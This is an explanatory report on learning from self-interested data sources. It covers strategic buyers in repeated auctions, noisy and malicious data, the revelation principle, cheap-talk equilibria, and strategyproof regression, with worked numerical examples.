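# Learning from self-interested data sources: what is impossible and what can still be learned

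## What it means to learn from someone with a stake in the result

Learning from self-interested data sources means inferring something from data whose suppliers care what the learner will do with the answer. The learner may be a person, a company or a program. The suppliers may gain by providing misleading data, as loan applicants might when facing a credit-scoring model, or annotators when rating a chatbot's answers. This report calls such a supplier a strategic source. Economists have studied the problem since the 1960s under the name of mechanism design, the theory of how to choose rules for people who hold private information. Computer scientists later studied it for prediction and pricing algorithms.

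Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study exchanges where websites sell advertisers the right to show one advertisement to one visitor. Often only one advertiser bids, so the seller's revenue depends entirely on the price it sets, and the same advertiser may return thousands of times a day. Suppose the seller starts at $1 and, over 1,000 rounds, cuts the price by a tenth after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. The advertiser values each showing at 80 cents. If she buys whenever the price is below her value, she refuses three times and then pays 72.9 cents in every remaining round. The seller takes about $727 and she is $71 better off. If she instead refuses the first 46 times, the price falls to just under 0.8 cents, and buying the remaining 954 showings costs her $7.49 in total and leaves her $756 better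 off.

A better learning algorithm makes this problem worse. Amin and colleagues point out that the faster an algorithm converges on the most profitable price, the sooner it reaches the low price that the advertiser's refusals suggest.

### Noise, strategy and sabotage

Data can also be wrong by accident, and accidents are much easier to deal with. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections. Each inspection gives the wrong verdict with some probability η below one half, independently of the others. Their remedy is to take, out of N candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest inspections. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of them on average. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with a share

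$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta),$$

which is larger, because η is below one half. Enough examples will expose the difference. To bring the error down to ε with probability 1 − δ, it suffices to have

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples. With 1,000 candidate rules, a permitted error of 20 per cent and 98 per cent confidence, that comes to about 1,600 examples when one verdict in five is wrong and about 14,400 when two in five are. Without noise, 55 would do. Noise makes data expensive, but more data cures it.

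The first step of this argument fails for the advertiser's refusals. An advertiser who really values the space at 0.8 cents, and buys whenever the price is below that, also refuses 46 times and then buys. The two records are identical, so a larger sample can't tell the two advertisers apart. Extra rounds even help the deceptive advertiser, who has longer to benefit from the low price and so can refuse more times and still come out ahead. The seller also has no fixed error rate to estimate, because the errors change with the seller's own rule.

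Sabotage is the other extreme. In the standard model, malicious noise, an adversary gets to replace each example with probability η, can substitute anything, and aims only to make the learner fail. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the noise rate then limits how low any learning algorithm's error can go. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* gives the exact threshold: once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), no sample, however large, gives error ε. For example, suppose two rules disagree about one traveller in nine, and a saboteur controls a tenth of the examples. The disputed travellers among the honest examples make up a tenth of the whole sample. The saboteur fills the tenth they control with travellers from the same group, but with the opposite verdict. Both verdicts are then equally common in that group,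 so the data look the same whichever rule is true.

Strategic data lie between the two, in what *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) calls the middle ground of noise models. Its example is the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from its store managers' requests. Popular items were scarce, and many managers adjusted their requests to get more of them. These managers wanted stock and had no wish to ruin the forecast. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a user who distorts a dataset to get a better model from an attacker who poisons the data to degrade it.

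The difference matters because a learner can remove a self-interested source's motive for lying, but can only limit the damage from an enemy. If the advertising seller fixes one price for all 1,000 rounds, the advertiser gains nothing by refusing a good offer, so her purchases become honest. This advantage depends on an extra assumption about what the source wants. In *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024), the learner builds knowledge of its opponent's likely incentives into its model. If that knowledge is wrong, the learner may lose the protection.

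### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of a set of parties, the actions open to each, and the payoff to each from every combination of actions. A best response is an action that gives a party its highest payoff given what the others do. A dominant strategy is a best response to anything the others might do. In an equilibrium, every party plays a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its action alone. A learning rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every source.

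A learner receives a report from a source and can either trust it or check it. Checking lowers the learner's payoff by 1. It happens too late to undo the harm of a false report, but it gets the source punished. Each cell gives the learner's payoff first and the source's second.

| | Source is honest | Source inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner trusts** | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Learner checks** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

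Trusting is the learner's dominant strategy because it gives the learner 4 rather than 3 if the source doesn't inflate, and 1 rather than 0 if it does. The source's best response to trust is to inflate, so the learner gets 1 in the only equilibrium.

Now let the learner announce in advance that it will check with probability c, and let the announcement bind it. This is commitment. Honesty pays the source 2 and inflating pays 3(1 − c), so honesty is a best response once c is at least one third. Against an honest source the learner earns 4 − c, which is highest at c = 1/3 and comes to about 3.67. Any lower rate of checking brings back the inflated reports and a payoff of at most 1. The figure of 3.67 is the learner's Stackelberg value, the most it can secure by moving first. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, write it for player 1 as

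$$\mathrm{StackVal}_1 = \max_{x}\ \max_{y \in \mathrm{BR}_2(x)} U_1(x, y).$$

Here x ranges over player 1's strategies, including randomised ones, BR₂(x) is the set of player 2's best responses to x, and U₁ is player 1's payoff. The second maximum breaks ties among those best responses in player 1's favour. At c = 1/3 the source is indifferent, but the learner can remove the tie by checking very slightly more often, which barely reduces its payoff.

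The announcement works only if the learner cannot back out of it. Once an honest report has arrived, checking it only costs the learner money, so a learner who could skip the check would do so, and a source who foresaw this would inflate the report. The learner must also know the source's payoffs to calculate the one-third figure. Much of the research on repeated games examines whether a learner who starts without that knowledge can acquire it as the game is repeated.

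Regret is the payoff a learner loses over many rounds compared with a stated benchmark, usually the best single action in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if the loss per round goes to zero. This measure is misleading in the advertising case. The advertiser refuses every price above 0.8 cents, so the best fixed price is 0.8 cents, which earns 8 dollars. The seller earned 7.49 dollars, so its regret is about 50 cents. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. A truthful buyer would have paid 80 cents a round, or 800 dollars in total, so the strategic regret is about 793 dollars.

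The more a source cares about the future, the more it will give up now to mislead the learner. The usual model multiplies the payoff in round t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The sum of these weights is the source's horizon. A myopic source considers only the current round, while a patient one gives later rounds full or nearly full weight. The advertiser who refused 46 times was fully patient. If each round were worth half as much to her as the one before, her horizon would be about two rounds, and her best plan would be to start buying in round five, at 65.6 cents, after only one more refusal than an honest advertiser would make.

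### One theorem for every procedure

A learner could question its sources in endless ways, such as auctions, questionnaires, or thousands of rounds of trial and error. An impossibility theorem has to rule out all of them, including those nobody has invented yet. The revelation principle, as stated in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), makes this manageable because a direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. In a direct mechanism, each party reports its private information and a fixed rule is applied to the reports, and in the one the theorem uses, reporting honestly is each party's best choice.

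In the advertiser's case, the proof replaces the 1,000 rounds with a form that asks for her value. The seller's computer then plays for her the sequence of refusals and purchases that an advertiser with the value she entered would have chosen. If she enters her true value of 80 cents, she gets her own best plan, which has 46 refusals. Any other number gets her a plan that she could have followed in the original game but did not prefer, so she has no reason to lie. Both sides get the same outcome as in the original game. The same construction works with many parties, and Roger Myerson's most general version covers procedures with many stages.

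To prove that no procedure can reach some goal, then, we only need to show that no honest direct mechanism can. *Popular information*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, gives the example of a piano whose owner and possible buyer each know only what it is worth to themselves. Results by Laffont and Maskin and by Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no honest, voluntary direct mechanism can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the piano more. By the revelation principle, no form of voluntary bargaining can achieve this either. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible mechanism produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least 0.25, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains. Amin and colleagues use the same kind of reduction to prove their lower bound on pricing, reducing a long series of sales to a single one.

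A learner can sometimes get around an impossibility theorem by breaking one of the conditions the revelation principle depends on. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) lists several that earlier authors had found. One is that the seller must fully commit to the rules, so a seller who reads "80 cents" on the form must still sell at 0.8. Another is that lying must be no harder than telling the truth. The principle can also fail when several designers compete for the same parties.

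It can also fail when some lies are impossible, a situation that *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) analyses. Suppose applicants have a true grade of 1, 2 or 3 and can exaggerate by at most one step, and a college wants to admit only those with a 2 or 3. If it admits everyone who reports a 2, applicants with a 1 get in as well. If it admits only those who report a 3, applicants with a 2 exaggerate and get in, while those with a 1 cannot. The college then admits exactly the applicants it wants, but it relies on false reports to do so. No rule under which everyone tells the truth does as well. The same paper proves that finding the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist, even with only two outcomes and applicants who all want the same thing.

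Even where the principle holds, it guarantees only that the good outcome is one equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria, and that the parties may end up in one of them.

### Finding out and profiting

The form shows that "learning" can mean either finding out the truth or being able to profit from it. The seller who uses the form knows the advertiser's value to the cent but cannot profit from that knowledge, and still earns 7.49 dollars.

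Amin and colleagues give another case, in which a seller sets every price at random, ignoring past purchases. The buyer then has no reason to pretend, and the seller soon has a good estimate of how her values are distributed. But once the seller's prices depend on what it has learned, a buyer who does not discount the future can adapt and cancel the advantage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find the same gap between learning something and benefiting from it in repeated games, where an uninformed player may learn with certainty which game it is in and yet, in every equilibrium, get less than its Stackelberg value. Knowledge from an independent source would avoid this problem, because the opponent could not respond by withholding it.

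A seller can also profit without learning much. One who posts a price of 50 cents in all 1,000 rounds earns 500 dollars but learns only that the advertiser's value is at least 50 cents. So even if a theorem rules out profit, a learner may still be able to identify the truth. The theorem may matter little to a learner who only wants to know the truth, such as a researcher running a survey.

### What the source controls and what the learner can do

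Chen and colleagues sort the research by what the sources can manipulate, what they want, and whether the learner may pay them. What the sources can manipulate mostly determines which theorems apply. In the model of Aryal and colleagues, the source controls a claim, which is free to send and which nobody can check. Zara's managers controlled labels, the answers attached to cases whose other details were public. In strategic classification, the subject of *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), people alter the features that a classifier uses, as an applicant might to raise a credit score. The advertiser controlled her actions over time. The table shows these four kinds of manipulation alongside the learner's main tools.

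| The source controls | Commit | Pay | Verify | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | Promise how each claim will affect the decision | Attach a price to each claim | Check some claims and penalise false ones | Compare claims with later events |
| **Labels** | Announce a fitting rule that leaves nothing to gain from a false label | Reward answers that help to predict other people's | Mix in questions with known answers | Let outcomes settle disputed labels |
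| **Features** | Publish the classifier, with a bar that allows for gaming | Subsidise real improvement | Audit documents | Retrain after seeing how people respond |
| **Actions over time** | Announce a pricing rule that reacts slowly or not at all | Reward choices that reveal a high value | Seldom possible, since motives are private | Delay using the data, so that an impatient source gains little from deceit |

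## Reports that cost nothing and cannot be checked

Learning is hardest when the learner cannot commit, pay, verify or wait. The source knows the truth, sends a message and loses nothing by sending a false one. Economists call this cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the learner can still find out.

Sometimes the learner can find out nothing from such reports. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of job applicants who describe their own ability. Every applicant wants the highest wage, so they all send whichever message earns it, and the employer pays everyone the same. Talk is informative only if sources who know different things also want different things. Crawford and Sobel therefore study a source whose preferred answer follows the truth but is always somewhat higher.

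### Why only rough answers get through

Suppose an engineer knows the right budget for a project, t, and a ministry chooses the actual budget, a. The ministry knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It loses (a − t)², so it wants the budget to equal t. The engineer loses (a − t − b)², so she wants the budget to be b more than t. Both sides know b.

Full honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the ministry believed every figure, an engineer with b = 0.05 who knew the right budget was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get what she wanted. If the ministry subtracted 0.05 from every report, she would report 0.50. Changing the language doesn't help, because if every value of t has its own message, the engineer can send the message for t + b.

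Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the engineer can only say "low", "medium" or "high", and the ministry responds to each word with the average of the budgets it covers. She can no longer exaggerate slightly, and saying "high" instead of "medium" may raise the budget well beyond what she wants.

Let the messages divide the range at cutoffs 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. The ministry answers the message for each interval with its midpoint. An engineer whose t lies exactly at a cutoff must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise engineers just across the cutoff would switch too. With squared losses, this puts her ideal budget halfway between the two answers:

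$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b,$$

so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths of all N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

For b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so at most three intervals are possible. The cutoffs are about 0.133 and 0.467, and the ministry responds to "low", "medium" and "high" with budgets of 0.067, 0.300 and 0.733. An engineer who knows that t is 0.45 would like a budget of 0.50. She says "medium" because the resulting budget is 0.20 too low, while "high" would give her one that is 0.233 too high. The "low" message is the most precise because it goes against her interest, while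 "high" covers more than half the range.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses these partitions as a benchmark for advice from large language models, because they usually give advice after seeing the facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. The table gives the finest partition for several biases. The last column shows how much the report reduces the learner's average squared error, which is 0.083 without a report.

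| Bias b | Intervals | Cutoffs | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

At b = 0.25, even two messages are too many. If "low" meant a budget close to 0, it would get an answer close to 0, and "high" would get about 0.5. An engineer whose t is 0 wants 0.25, which is equally close to both answers, and every other engineer prefers "high".

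The vagueness also hurts the engineer. Her average loss is the ministry's plus b², or about 0.018 when b is 0.05. If she could commit to reporting honestly before learning t, her average loss would be only 0.0025, but once she knows t, she would rather exaggerate.

The result also holds without squared losses or a uniform range. Crawford and Sobel assume that each side has a single best action for every truth, that both want a higher action when the truth is higher, and that the source always wants a higher action than the learner does. Equilibria then exist with every number of intervals from 1 up to a maximum, N*. Under a further regularity condition, both sides expect to do better with more intervals, and N* rises as their preferences come closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the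 original existence proof, but the theorem still holds.

### When the report is a training set

Aryal and colleagues apply this reasoning to machine learning. The source has a private dataset and can submit any dataset it likes. The learner then chooses a model, which is a list of weights. The source wants the learner to use the model that best fits the private data, shifted by a fixed vector **b**. In the paper's loan-scoring example, the model that best fits three applicants' data gives income and credit score a weight of 1/3 each. The source would prefer 13/30 each, so **b** is (0.1, 0.1). The results depend only on the difference between the models the source and the learner prefer, so they also cover an honest user who faces a biased system, the case that motivates the paper.

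The learner uses the data only to choose a model, so two datasets with the same best-fitting model are effectively the same message. If the model has a single weight between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the bias is 0.1, then the learner can find out only whether the weight is above or below 0.3, even from a million rows of data.

Their first theorem gives a test for whether anything at all gets through in one dimension. Take any continuous prior, meaning the learner's beliefs before the report, that gives some probability to every part of the range from 0 to 1. Let L(t) be the average of the true weights below t and H(t) the average of those above it. An informative equilibrium exists if and only if some t between 0 and 1 satisfies

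$$t + b = \frac{L(t) + H(t)}{2}.$$

If such a t exists, the source can report "below t" or "above t", and the learner answers with L(t) or H(t). The source's gain from reporting "above" rises with the true weight and changes sign at t, so the source has no reason to lie. Conversely, suppose there is an equilibrium with any number of intervals. Merging all the intervals above its lowest cutoff into one can only raise the upper average, so at that cutoff the right side of the equation is at least as large as the left. Merging all the intervals below its highest cutoff can only lower the lower average, so there the inequality reverses. The two sides must therefore be equal at some t between the two cutoffs.

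With a uniform prior, L(t) is t/2 and H(t) is (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b. So t is positive only if b is less than 1/4, the same limit as for the engineer.

### What the conflict leaves alone

When there is more than one weight, the learner can still get some information from the source, whatever the source's bias. Aryal and colleagues prove this for a prior that is spherically symmetric (the same in every direction from its mean) and not concentrated on a single point. In the loan example, the source wants both weights raised by the same amount. It does not want to change the difference between them, so the learner can believe its report of whether income or credit score deserves more weight.

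The proof takes a direction **v** perpendicular to **b** and splits the space of models in two through the mean, with **v** pointing into one half. The source reports which half contains the true model, **w**. By symmetry, the learner's two possible answers are equally far from the mean along **v**, so the source prefers the answer on the same side as its ideal, **w** + **b**. Because **b** has no component along **v**, **w** + **b** is always on the same side as **w**, and the source reports the correct half however large **b** is.

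Sobel describes a related result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a source who cannot credibly report the value of any single item may still be able to rank them credibly. For example, a manager who inflates every employee's rating may still be honest about who is best.

Under a stronger assumption, everything at right angles to the conflict gets through exactly. Write the true model as a coordinate s along **b** and a remainder **z**, and suppose that the two are statistically independent. If the source reports a false remainder **z′** and an interval that the learner answers with s′, its loss is

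$$(s' - s - \lVert \mathbf{b}\rVert)^2 + \lVert \mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z}\rVert^2.$$

The second term is smallest when **z′** is the truth, so lying about the remainder only hurts the source. The learner gets the same rough intervals as before along **b**. The argument requires **z** to be independent of s, because otherwise the source could change the learner's estimate of s by misreporting **z**, and it might gain by doing so.

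Aryal and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this result on four real datasets, which covered credit approval, law school admission, census incomes and online loans. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on each dataset, and estimated the prior by retraining every model on 50 resampled versions of the data. The bias had a random direction and a length between 0.005 and 0.10. They ran 12 trials for each of the eight pairs of dataset and model, and compared the source's payoff with what it would have received if the learner had ignored its report.

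Reporting helped on average in all eight combinations, but the average gains were small, from 0.0002 to 0.023. They also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation larger than the mean in seven of the eight combinations. The linear classifier on the credit approval data gained in every trial, while the other combinations gained in 50 to 83 per cent of trials. With noise added to the reports, the average gain on the census data fell to −0.0033 for the linear classifier and −0.011 for the neural network.

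The real data also often violated the independence assumption. The algorithm's reports formed an exact equilibrium in only 50 of the 96 trials without noise. In the other 46, a source with some possible dataset could have done better by sending a different report. The linear classifier on the credit approval data had the most consistent gains, but the reports formed an equilibrium in only 2 of its 12 trials. The gains therefore depend partly on sources following the algorithm even when they would do better by lying, and they are weak evidence that the theorem holds for ordinary training data.

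### Asking a second source

A single source gives the learner only a rough answer along the direction in which their interests conflict. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the question has more than one dimension, two sources can typically reveal the whole truth, however large their biases.

Suppose a payroll firm and a credit bureau both know the correct weights on income and credit score, w₁ and w₂. The payroll firm wants them shifted by (0.2, 0.1) and the bureau by (0, 0.1). The learner asks each for the quantity that the other wants to inflate. It asks the bureau for 2w₁ + w₂, which rises fastest in the direction of the payroll firm's bias, and it asks the payroll firm for w₂. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the honest answers are 1.6 and 0.4, and the learner can solve for both weights.

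If the payroll firm says 0.5 instead, the learner will conclude that the weights are 0.55 and 0.5. The firm wanted 0.8 and 0.5, so its squared loss rises from 0.05 to 0.0625. Saying 0.3 raises the loss to the same value. With the bureau's answer fixed, the payroll firm can move the model only along a line perpendicular to its bias, and the true weights are the point on that line closest to the weights it wants. The same is true of the bureau.

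This works even if the biases are huge, but not if they lie along the same line, because the two questions would then be the same. The learner must also know the direction of each bias, and both sources must know the whole truth. Battaglini's 1999 working version shows that the equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that a source is mistaken. It assumes that the truth could lie anywhere in the space, so any pair of answers describes a possible truth. If the weights had to stay between 0 and 1, some pairs would describe no possible truth, and the learner would need a rule for handling them. With squared losses, talking beforehand doesn't help the two sources, because the game has no other equilibrium for them to agree on. The scheme would fail if the sources had a binding agreement or a common owner.

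In one dimension, a second source is much less useful. If both sources want a higher figure, the learner can take the lower of their two reports. Neither source can raise the result by exaggerating alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. But exaggerating carries no penalty, and it raises the result whenever the other source has overestimated by mistake. Battaglini shows that even a tiny chance of such mistakes destroys the equilibrium. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to hold under a broad class of beliefs about such errors, and again finds that the learner can learn only which interval contains the true value. Results are best when the sources' biases are small and opposite.

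### How much depends on the assumptions

The example above assumed that the ministry knows the engineer's bias exactly. Suppose instead that it believes b is 0.05 and gives the three answers worked out above, but b is really 0.15. The engineer now says "high" whenever t is above 0.367 instead of 0.467, and the ministry's average squared error rises from 0.016 to 0.029. The error would be even larger if the ministry knew the true bias, because it would revise its answers, the engineer would adapt, and the best equilibrium left would have two intervals and an error of 0.043. By sticking to its mistaken answers, the ministry gets some of the benefit of commitment. It may not stick to them for long, though, since it hears "high" 63 per cent of the time when it expects 53 per cent.

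The limit of 1/4 depends on the prior. If the probability density rises in proportion to the true value, the condition of Aryal and colleagues can be met for any bias below 1/3. If the density falls steadily to zero at the top of the range, the limit is 1/6. With a bias of 0.2, some information gets through in the first case and none in the second. Both sides must also have the same prior and know that they do. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a real learner may have only a partial estimate from past dealings, and users may disagree about the learner's model.

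*Noisy talk* shows that in the uniform case with squared losses, a small amount of random error in the messages can make both parties better off for almost every bias. Suppose b is 0.3, too large for any information to get through a reliable channel, and one in ten "high" messages arrives as "low". "Low" no longer proves that the right budget is small, so the ministry responds to it with a budget of 0.27 rather than one near zero. An engineer whose t is below about 0.116 now prefers sending "low" to sending "high", which gets 0.56 if it arrives correctly. The ministry's average squared error falls by about 16 per cent.

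The source may also have to work to learn the truth. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015), the source decides how much to find out, at a cost. It then passes on everything it knows, but the learner still gets a rough answer because the source investigates in less detail.

Communication may also fail completely. If the ministry ignores every message, the engineer has no reason to make her messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the ministry is right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium always exists, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing.

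Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, give a reason to expect the most informative equilibrium. An equilibrium fails their test if a source with the lowest possible truth would rather prove it than accept the equilibrium outcome. When b is 0.05, an engineer whose t is 0 wants a budget of 0.05. Babbling gives her 0.5 and the two-interval equilibrium gives her 0.2, so she would rather prove the truth and get 0 than accept either. The three-interval equilibrium gives her 0.067, which she prefers to 0. Under Crawford and Sobel's regularity condition, only the most informative equilibrium passes this test. Chen, Kartik and Sobel also show that when lying carries a small penalty, or some people are honest, the equilibria approach ones that pass it.

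*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same equilibrium by a different method. It assumes that higher messages always go with higher truths and higher actions, and lets each side repeatedly adopt its best response to the other. Under the same regularity condition, this process converges to the most informative equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the source uses only the highest messages available, so it always exaggerates, and the learner allows for this. Learning by trial and error may work less well. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that in its model, reinforcement learning never settles on a stable language when the two sides' preferences differ. In concurrent work, however, Condorelli and Furlan ran simulations in which such learners passed on a substantial amount of information.

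People tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiment in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders' messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than predicted. Average payoffs were still close to the predicted ones. A learner can't always count on senders being this honest, or on judging their honesty correctly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites other experiments in which receivers gave biased messages too much or too little weight.

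## Labels from people who care how the model treats them

The engineer in the last section wanted a higher budget than the ministry did. People who supply labels often want an accurate model, as the learner does, but each cares most about its accuracy for themselves, so their interests conflict with each other's. The learner in this section can also commit to a fitting rule, which it announces and then applies to whatever labels arrive, but it pays nobody.

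Suppose three people's true values are 0, 4 and 5, and the learner must use one figure for all of them. The mean, 3, minimises the sum of squared errors. The third person wants the figure to be 5, and gets it by reporting 11. The others can do the same. If reports can be any number, there is no equilibrium, because each person can move the mean to their own value, and they want different values.

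The median is 4, and nobody can get a result they prefer by lying. If the third person reports anything above 4, the median stays the same, and if she reports less than 4, it falls. The first person can only raise it, and the second already has what he wants. But the median's squared errors add up to 17, compared with 14 for the mean. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, call this kind of loss the price of strategyproofness. They measure it by the approximation ratio, which is the worst-case value of the rule's squared error divided by the lowest possible squared error on the true labels. In this example the median's error is 1.21 times the lowest possible, and for a single shared figure it is never more than 2 times.

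### When people may rank the options in any order

The median works because the possible answers lie on a line. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, compare the general case to an election whose candidates are the models the learner might choose. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that such elections have almost no strategyproof rules. Suppose each person reports a ranking without ties, every ranking is possible, and a deterministic rule picks one option. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favourite among the options that can win always wins.

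The proof is short for two people and three options, say a nurse and a doctor choosing between triage models A, B and C, each of which can win. A winner must keep winning if someone changes their ranking without moving any option from below the winner to above it. Suppose the nurse makes such a change and the winner switches from A to B. If she preferred B under her old ranking, she would have gained by reporting the new one. If she preferred A, she still does, and would now gain by reporting the old one. So an option both people rank first must win, since they can start from any reports that make it win and move it to the top.

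Now suppose the nurse reports A > B > C and the doctor reports B > A > C. C can't win, because the doctor could then get A by ranking it first. Suppose A wins. If the doctor switches to B > C > A, B can't win, because he would then have gained by reporting this ranking instead of his original one. C can't win either, because the nurse could then get B by ranking it first. So A wins even though the doctor ranks it last, and it must therefore win whenever the nurse ranks it first, whatever the doctor reports.

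The nurse also gets her first choice when it is B or C. Suppose she reports C > A > B and the doctor reports B > C > A. B can't win, because she could get A by ranking it first, and A can't win, because he could get C by ranking it first. So C wins, and it still wins if she swaps A and B in her report. The previous paragraph's argument, with the letters changed, then shows that C wins whenever she ranks it first. The same steps work for B, so the nurse is a dictator. If B had won at the start, the doctor would have been the dictator. Induction extends the result to more people and options.

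Randomising helps only a little. In 1977 Gibbard studied rules that turn people's rankings into lotteries over the options, and required that nobody could raise their expected utility by giving a false ranking, whatever utilities lay behind their true one. Honesty must then give each person the highest possible chance of getting one of their top k options, for every k. Swapping two adjacent options in a ranking changes only one of these top-k sets, so only the probabilities of those two options can change. Gibbard showed that every such rule is a lottery over rules that either respond to only one person or choose between only two fixed options. If an option that everyone ranks first must always win, the only rules left are random dictatorships, which draw a person with fixed probabilities and pick that person's favourite.

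### Preferences with a single peak

The theorem assumes that any ranking is possible, but someone whose true value is 0 never prefers 5 to 4. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has a best value and, on either side of it, likes values less the further away they are. The proof above then fails, because it uses rankings that put each of the three options last, and nobody with single-peaked preferences puts the middle one last.

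Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which rules this makes possible. As Chen and colleagues recount, every strategyproof rule that treats n people alike takes the median of their reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, called phantoms, some of which may be infinite. With three people, two phantoms at −∞ and two at +∞ cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median. With phantoms at −∞, 2, 2 and +∞, the result is 2 unless all three people report more than 2 or all three report less. These rules are also group strategyproof, meaning that no group can help one of its members by lying without hurting another.

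### From medians to regression

In regression, one model gives different people different predictions. The standard version of the problem assumes that everyone's features are public (a later section covers people who can change them) and that each person supplies one label and cares only about their own prediction.

Suppose a retail chain forecasts each shop's demand by multiplying its floor space by a constant a. One large store has floor space 10 and true demand 30, and eleven kiosks each have floor space 1 and true demand 2. Every manager wants an accurate forecast for their own shop, since shortages and unsold stock are both costly. Least squares on the true demands gives a = 2.90, so the large store's forecast is 29.0. Its manager can raise this to exactly 30 by reporting a demand of 31.1.

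The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, so the natural extension is to choose the model that minimises that sum. Dekel and colleagues proved that this rule is group strategyproof if the set of models is convex, meaning it includes every blend of its members, and the learner breaks ties in a suitable fixed way.

Their proof supposes that some people lie, and that their lies change the model from f to g without leaving any liar worse off. It can assume that each liar's false label equals g's prediction for them, since moving the label there only makes g fit better. Wherever a liar's prediction changed, it moved towards their true label, so the true and false labels lie on the same side of the old prediction. An absolute error changes by one unit for each unit the prediction moves, however far away the label is. Blending a little of g into f therefore changes a liar's error by the same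 amount whether it is measured against the true label or the false one. Since f is the best fit to the true labels, the blend can't fit them better, and so can't fit the false ones better. The total error is convex, so g can't fit the false labels better than f either. The two models therefore fit the false labels equally well, and the learner breaks ties by choosing the smaller model, so it picks f both times.

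This argument fails for squared errors because a more distant label has more influence on the result. Dekel and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit. Unless there is only one model or the models can fit every set of labels exactly, some sets of true labels give someone a reason to lie. Losses that grow more slowly than the absolute error can also give people a reason to lie. If the true values are 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the learner minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors, it chooses 2. By reporting 4 instead of 6, the fourth person can change the choice to 4, which is closer to their true value.

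Chen and colleagues show that the learner can weight people by their public features, or add a convex penalty for complicated models, and still have a group strategyproof rule. Other changes that look just as harmless can make the rule no longer strategyproof. For example, counting each unit of underprediction as 0.4 and each unit of overprediction as 0.6 is strategyproof when the learner estimates a single number, but not in general for regression.

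The learner can also use medians to fit a line directly. It splits people into a left and a right group by their public feature, then picks the line that makes the median residual (label minus prediction) zero in each group. Suppose some people lie and the line changes. Two lines cross at most once, so in at least one group the new line is entirely above or below the old one. If it is above, the median residual in that group can still be zero only if someone whose true label was on or below the old line reported a higher one. That person's prediction has moved further from their true label, so the lie hurt them. Chen and colleagues extend this method to any number of features.

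Perote and Perote-Peña claimed in 2004 to prove that a wider family of median-based lines was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found counterexamples. In one, with six people, a person whose true label is 3 raises their prediction from 1 to 1.8 by reporting 1.8 instead of 3.

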